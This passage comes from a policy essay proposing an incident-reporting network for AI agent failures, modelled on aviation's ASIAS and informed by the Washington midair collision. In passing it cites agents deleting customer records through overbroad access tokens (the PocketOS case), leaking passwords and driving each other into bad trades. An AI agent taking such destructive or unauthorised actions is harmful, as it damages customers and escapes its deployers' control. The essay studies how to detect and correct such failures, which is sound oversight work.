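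Mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. For agents, the law could require reports of serious harm, where the case for compulsion is strongest. A sentinel network could then collect the smaller failures and near misses, which are far more common and take cooperation to find.

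### Can a safe harbour shield negligence?

Suppose a company saves a day's work by giving an agent an access token that can delete every customer's records, and the agent deletes them. If reporting the failure promptly protected the company from all consequences, its customers would bear the loss, and other companies would have less reason to restrict their own tokens. Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept such a deal for AI companies after the summer's break-ins.

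Aviation is not a precedent for a deal that generous. The FAA waives its own penalties, but an injured passenger can still sue. Even when penalties are waived, pilots have a strong reason to be careful because they are on board. A software company whose agent wipes a customer's database may lose some business, but most of the damage falls on others.

Legal protection commonly covers the report but not the underlying facts. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital's confidential analysis for a patient safety organisation generally can't be used in court, but the patient's medical record can. A law for agents could similarly protect what a site tells the network while leaving the original trace available to a court, so customers could still prove their case. However, the trace is often the most damaging evidence against the company, and a network may require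 members to keep traces they would otherwise have deleted. Such a safe harbour would remove only part of the $30,000 expected loss in the example.

Lawmakers could also borrow the FAA's conditions, including a short deadline and no protection for crimes or repeated violations. The condition that a violation be inadvertent is harder to apply to a company, because almost every agent failure is unintended. The test would have to concern the company's own choices. For example, a member might lose protection if it did nothing for 30 days after the network warned it about a dangerous permission.

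That condition also makes it legally risky to receive a warning. Unlike a company outside the network, a member could not claim to have been unaware of the danger. Publishing the warnings would reduce this advantage of staying out, because a court could expect any careful deployer to have read them.

The FAA's exclusion of accidents suggests a further limit, with protection covering reports of near misses and minor incidents but not of serious harm. Companies would not be protected when they report the failures they most want to hide, but those are the failures that victims and suppliers are most likely to notice and that a mandatory law can most easily cover. Only the company itself may know about a near miss, so a promise of protection has more influence on whether anyone else hears about it.

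## Who runs the network and who acts on its warnings

Companies will soon stop reporting near misses if nobody acts on the reports. A network needs a host to analyse the reports and people who are required to respond to the host's findings. The closest working precedent is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme in which US airlines have pooled safety data since 2007.

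### How airlines pool their data

Airlines mainly send ASIAS flight-recorder data, which show how crews flew each aircraft, and employees' written reports of mistakes and hazards. Analysts combine these with radar tracks, weather data and air traffic controllers' reports (FAA, 2020). For a badly judged landing approach, they might see the aircraft's path, its speed and the pilot's explanation.

The FAA runs the programme, but MITRE, a non-profit company that operates a research centre for the agency, holds the data. Airlines would not share sensitive data until there were rules to protect it. Under those rules, the data can be used only to find and fix widespread safety problems, never to punish anyone. At first the airlines also insisted on keeping their flight data in their own data centres. This made analysis inefficient, and as trust grew they agreed to a central system. A network of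 AI deployers could develop the same way, starting with queries that members run on their own traces.

The transport department's inspector general has audited the programme twice. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that an airline can log in to a portal and compare its figures with the combined figures of similar airlines. A board with members from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions approves every study. The findings go to a separate group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which decides whether industry or government should act.

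ASIAS grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, when its members accounted for 95% of US airline operations. But only 24 of the 44 sent recorder data, which covered about 41% of operations, and ASIAS had none for some aircraft types that made 100,000 to 360,000 flights a year. One airline captured only 60 to 75% of its recorder data because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest. By September 2020 ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, fewer than in 2013, yet they represented 99% of operations, according to DOT Office of Inspector General (2021). An AI network should publish its coverage by model and type of task, because the number of members is a poor measure of that coverage.

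One early study examined false or overcautious warnings, mostly in Northern California, that aircraft were too close to the ground. Crews who hear many such warnings may start to ignore them. The findings helped analysts locate other places with frequent alerts, and the FAA developed a measure to reduce them. By 2013 the safety team had identified 76 safety measures since the programme began, of which 5 resulted from confidential ASIAS data. That is a modest result for six years' work, but pooled data can prompt action before anyone dies. The FAA quotes Michael Quiello, a United Airlines executive who co-chaired the team, describing one set of measures as the first the team had approved that was not prompted by a fatal accident.

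The inspector general's main criticism was that the FAA's own inspectors, who oversee the airlines, could not see trends from the confidential data. In a survey, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who had heard of ASIAS thought national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to share trends by December 2010, then postponed this to December 2015. The 2021 audit found that inspectors still had no access to national trends, and that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

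The FAA had reason to be careful, since airlines might stop sharing data if inspectors used it against them. But a trend for a type of aircraft doesn't have to identify an airline. Similarly, a regulator could see an AI model's failure rate without learning which deployers reported the failures.

### Close encounters over Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, found that several systems had contained evidence of the danger before the collision. The figures in this table come from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026).

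| Evidence about helicopters and airliners near the airport | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85, or about 18 a year |
| Passes within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 390 a month |
| Passes within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 5.6 a month |

The NTSB also found 15,214 close encounters in 944,179 commercial operations, or about one in 62 (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of those encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about 26 a year, not far from the 18 a year that pilots reported, although the two sets may not cover the same events. Open reporting and automatic measurement had both detected the problem, so better detection alone would probably not have prevented the collision.

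Part of the trouble was that nobody was responsible for monitoring close encounters. Automated data on them were available to ASIAS, but its analysts did not actively monitor the data. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. One FAA system automatically flagged risky events and produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and close passes were often within the rules because controllers let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight. An AI network could repeat this mistake if its reviewers checked only whether an agent had permission to do something, and not whether the permission itself was dangerous.

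The data also failed to reach people who could have used them. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, took part but had no access to the automated measurements. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been triggering collision warnings in airliners' cockpits, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

Controllers in the airport's tower knew about the danger but could not remove it. After a near collision at the same spot in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating the section of helicopter route beside the airport. Senior managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots", but the FAA refused because that category was for movements on the ground. On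 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the section of route from the chart.

The pattern is easier to recognise in hindsight. Thousands of close encounters had passed without a collision, and Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chairman, told CBS News that the warnings "just looked like noise in the data". A network that tracks hundreds of agent failures will also collect many alarming patterns that never lead to a disaster. Its analysts need a way to judge severity in advance, for instance by asking how much harm the next failure would do if the last safeguard did not work.

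The FAA has since used similar data at the Las Vegas airport, where it says helicopter close encounters fell 30% within three weeks of action. Three weeks is a short period, but the result suggests that such data can be useful once somebody acts on it. The FAA's problems extended beyond Washington. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) reports that the inspector general found that the FAA had no integrated approach to analysing runway incursions, which limited its ability to spot new risks.

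In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of them, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. It asked for a reply within 90 days. FedScoop quotes Homendy complaining that the FAA was still not developing a simple definition of a close call. The FAA's position was awkward throughout because the division that managed the air traffic also reviewed the reports about that traffic.

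### Permission, participation and money

Analysts sometimes know what to look for but lack permission to look for it. The Seattle Flu Study, which began in 2018, collected nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms across the Seattle area. When the first known US case of COVID-19 appeared nearby in January 2020, the study's researchers realised that their samples might show whether the virus was spreading. State and federal officials would not let them test for it and report the results, because the participants had agreed to a study of flu and the laboratory was not certified to run tests that guide patients' care.

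The researchers began testing anyway on 25 February, *The New York Times* reported that March, and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not recently travelled. Officials then told them to stop. The rules had a sound purpose, since an uncertified test can give patients wrong results. Testing in January might also have found little, because the virus was probably still rare then. But there was no quick way to weigh those concerns against the value of an early warning.

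The same thing could happen with agent traces. Suppose members had agreed only to searches for unwanted deletions, and a newspaper reported that agents were leaking passwords. The host might need new approval from 200 legal departments before it could search for leaks. The membership agreement should therefore let a named person approve an urgent search for a new kind of failure within a day, with a review afterwards. It should also specify who would tell the people affected.

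The CDC launched BioSense in 2003 to detect bioterrorism and disease outbreaks from hospital data, but it had trouble getting hospitals to take part. Some hospital leaders did not want to send information directly to the federal government, and critics in Congress and local health departments questioned the system's cost and usefulness. A redesign around 2011 gave each state control of its own secure area, had state health officials lead the system's governance, and widened its purpose to everyday health monitoring. Bioterrorist attacks are so rare that a system built mainly to detect them gives hospitals little benefit most of the time. An AI network that only detected catastrophes would have the same problem, but routine comparisons of agents would give its members a reason to stay.

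An established network can also lose its funding. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, helps US state and local governments defend themselves against hackers. For about two decades, federal money kept basic membership free. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut part of the money in March 2025 and let its funding agreement end that September. The MS-ISAC switched to paid membership, and a sister centre for election offices closed. Fees are hardest on small towns, which often have the weakest defences and the fewest staff to replace the service.

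A fee could also cancel out what AI deployers gain by joining. In the earlier invented example, each member was $10,000 a year better off than with no network, before any charge for the host. If the host employed ten people at $200,000 each, splitting the $2 million bill equally among the 200 members would use up that whole gain. Charging by the number of agent tasks would make membership cheaper for small firms, which are the hardest to recruit. A public grant could cover part of the bill, with enough in reserve to run the network for a year if the grant ended.

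### Four possible hosts

A government agency can bring public money and legal powers, which it could use to require companies to preserve evidence. It is already responsible for protecting people who are not customers of any member. However, companies are reluctant to report their failures to an organisation that can punish them, which is why NASA rather than the FAA receives pilots' reports. BioSense met similar reluctance even though the CDC's job was not to punish hospitals. A government host is also vulnerable to budget cuts and changes in political priorities, and it may be slow to publicise failures in agents that the government uses.

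A non-profit organisation with no products to sell and no power to fine anyone is easier to trust. MITRE, for example, won the airlines' trust. But a non-profit cannot make anyone act, and it may hesitate to criticise its funders. MITRE handled the data well, but that did not make the FAA respond to them.

An industry body could probably start soonest, because its members know the technology and can agree on rules without waiting for legislation. The alliance behind SAFE already has members willing to discuss such an exchange. But the companies that pay for an industry body tend to choose what it studies and have an interest in keeping embarrassing results private. Outsiders may learn of problems too late or not at all. For example, the financial companies' group knew about the ILOVEYOU virus before the government did. Independent board members and a fixed duty to publish would reduce this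 risk.

A model developer would be the cheapest host, because it already sees activity from thousands of deployers and could fix some faults itself. It would also have the clearest conflict of interest. If it found its newest model failing twice as often as a competitor's, it would have to publish damaging news about its own product, much as the FAA's traffic managers had to judge their own routes. It would have no data on competitors' models unless those competitors supplied it, and deployers might not want their supplier to keep a record of their mistakes. Developers are better suited to contributing data and receiving warnings than to running the network.

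A non-profit seems the best host for a first network, provided that it does not depend on one funder and that a regulator can act on what it finds. The network would resemble ASIAS, with two changes. The ASIAS board approves every analysis, but the host's analysts should be free to investigate any alarm, so that members cannot prevent a study of their own agents. The board should set only the general rules and budget. The host should also have a named officer who follows each alarm until somebody has resolved it.

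### Who may see and publish the findings

Most inspectors learned of ASIAS's findings only through reports with limited distribution and closed meetings held twice a year, and the FAA gave attendees no copies of the slides. Such secrecy can hurt companies outside the programme. Colgan Air had no fully working programme for analysing recorder data when one of its aircraft crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people. The DOT Office of Inspector General noted in 2013 that the NTSB thought the airline might have benefited from other carriers' information about the same type of aircraft.

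The network could publish failure rates for named models and agent software while keeping its members' names confidential. Other companies could then avoid a faulty version or restrict what it may do. Developers would object if a model looked bad because companies gave it harder tasks, so the host should publish rates by type of task and state how uncertain those rates are. As with other totals, it should withhold any rate based on data from too few members.

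Members and developers should have a short period before publication to correct factual errors, and a longer delay if publication would help attackers exploit an unfixed weakness. Neither should be able to block publication. Anthropic's agreements with its outside researchers already work somewhat like this.

Outside researchers can ask questions that the network's members would rather avoid or have not thought of. In 2020, 13 years after ASIAS began, the FAA still described controlled access for university researchers as a future possibility that needed approval. There is only weak evidence that outsiders would have noticed the danger over Washington sooner, because the journalists and investigators who analysed the data after the collision already knew which airport to examine. Still, access has few drawbacks if researchers send queries to members' data and receive only results that pass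 the usual privacy checks. An independent panel should choose among their proposals and publish its reasons for refusing any.

### Who can demand a fix

Several companies may be able to act on a warning about an agent. In the PocketOS case, the deployer could have restricted the access token, Cursor could have required approval for deletions, and Anthropic could have trained the model to be more cautious. Railway made the quickest lasting fix by changing its API. The host should therefore send each warning to every company that could reduce the danger and ask one of them to coordinate the response.

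Members can usually act first, because they don't need the developer's help to return to an earlier version, remove a permission or require a person's approval. But if the fault is in the model, thousands of deployers outside the network will still have it, and only the developer can correct it for all of them.

The host could gain some power over developers through its members' contracts. If large customers bought models only from developers that agreed by contract to respond to the network's warnings, a developer that ignored a warning would be in breach. A small deployer has little chance of negotiating such a term alone, so the network could draft a standard clause for all its members. This would work less well for open-weight models, since a company that downloads one may have no contract with the developer that would let it demand a correction.

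Publicity is a weaker tool, but it is available from the start. A public list of unanswered alarms would show customers and insurers which developers have not responded.

Only a regulator can compel a developer that resists both. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model, and to fine a developer that does not comply. The host could refer an alarm to the Commission when a developer does not answer. The referral would need enough detail for officials to check the fault, which is another reason to preserve traces. If referrals were automatic after a fixed time, the host would not have to decide whether to offend a developer that helps fund it.

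For some failures, it may be unclear who is responsible for fixing them. Reid and colleagues aim to identify who can act on each risk from interacting agents, and say that no existing actor is responsible for some of these risks. For example, if two companies' agents repeatedly drive each other into bad trades, each company may reasonably claim that its own agent works as designed. The host should then bring the companies together and, if they cannot agree on who should change what, publish the problem as unresolved.

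### How quickly someone must respond

Most existing deadlines are for reporting an incident to an authority. The EU's shortest limit for high-risk systems is 2 days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Prompt reporting is not enough if nobody has to decide how to respond.

Failures accumulate while deployers wait for a fix. If all 200 members of the example network used the faulty release from the earlier example, which fails once per 10,000 tasks, they would have about 33 of these failures a day. They would have roughly 470 if the developer took 14 days to fix the fault, and 3,000 if it took 90 days, the time the NTSB gave the FAA just to reply. Failures at deployers outside the network would add to these totals.

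A possible schedule for serious alarms is:

| Time from alarm | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Host | Check that the data are sound, and warn members that use the affected version |
| 3 days | Developer or other supplier | Name a person in charge and suggest a temporary precaution |
| 14 days | Developer or other supplier | Fix the fault, restrict the feature, or reject the alarm with written reasons |
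| 30 days | Host | Publish the alarm and the response, or state that there was none |
| 60 days | Host | Report whether the failure rate has fallen |

The developer needs the right to reject alarms because some will be wrong at any threshold. Requiring a full response to every alarm could also make people pay less attention to them. Control towers have this problem. Homendy cites estimates that 81 to 87% of the conflict alerts controllers receive are nuisances, and investigators could hear an alert behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the half hour before the Washington collision. The alerts looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict, so the NTSB recommended grading them by severity. An AI network could apply its binding deadlines only to alarms about severe or fast-growing failures and list the rest in a monthly bulletin.

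An employee at a member site who sees a serious danger should be able to raise an alarm without waiting for a count to cross a threshold, and should get the same written answer by the same deadline. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The tower controllers in Washington had identified the dangerous route years before the collision, but their managers had no deadline for answering them.

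The network may find local fixes faster by investigating some alarms individually. The Flight Safety Foundation described early signs that NTSB investigations of individual near collisions could quickly reduce local risks, whereas large-scale data analysis might take years to produce a wider remedy. It would therefore be sensible for the host to employ a few investigators who can read traces and talk to the engineers involved.

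Once a fix exists, the host should compare the failure rate at sites that have installed it with the rate at sites that have not. A simultaneous drop at all sites might only mean that members stopped using the agent for risky tasks after the warning. If the rate has not fallen where the fix is installed, the alarm should stay open and the deadlines should restart.
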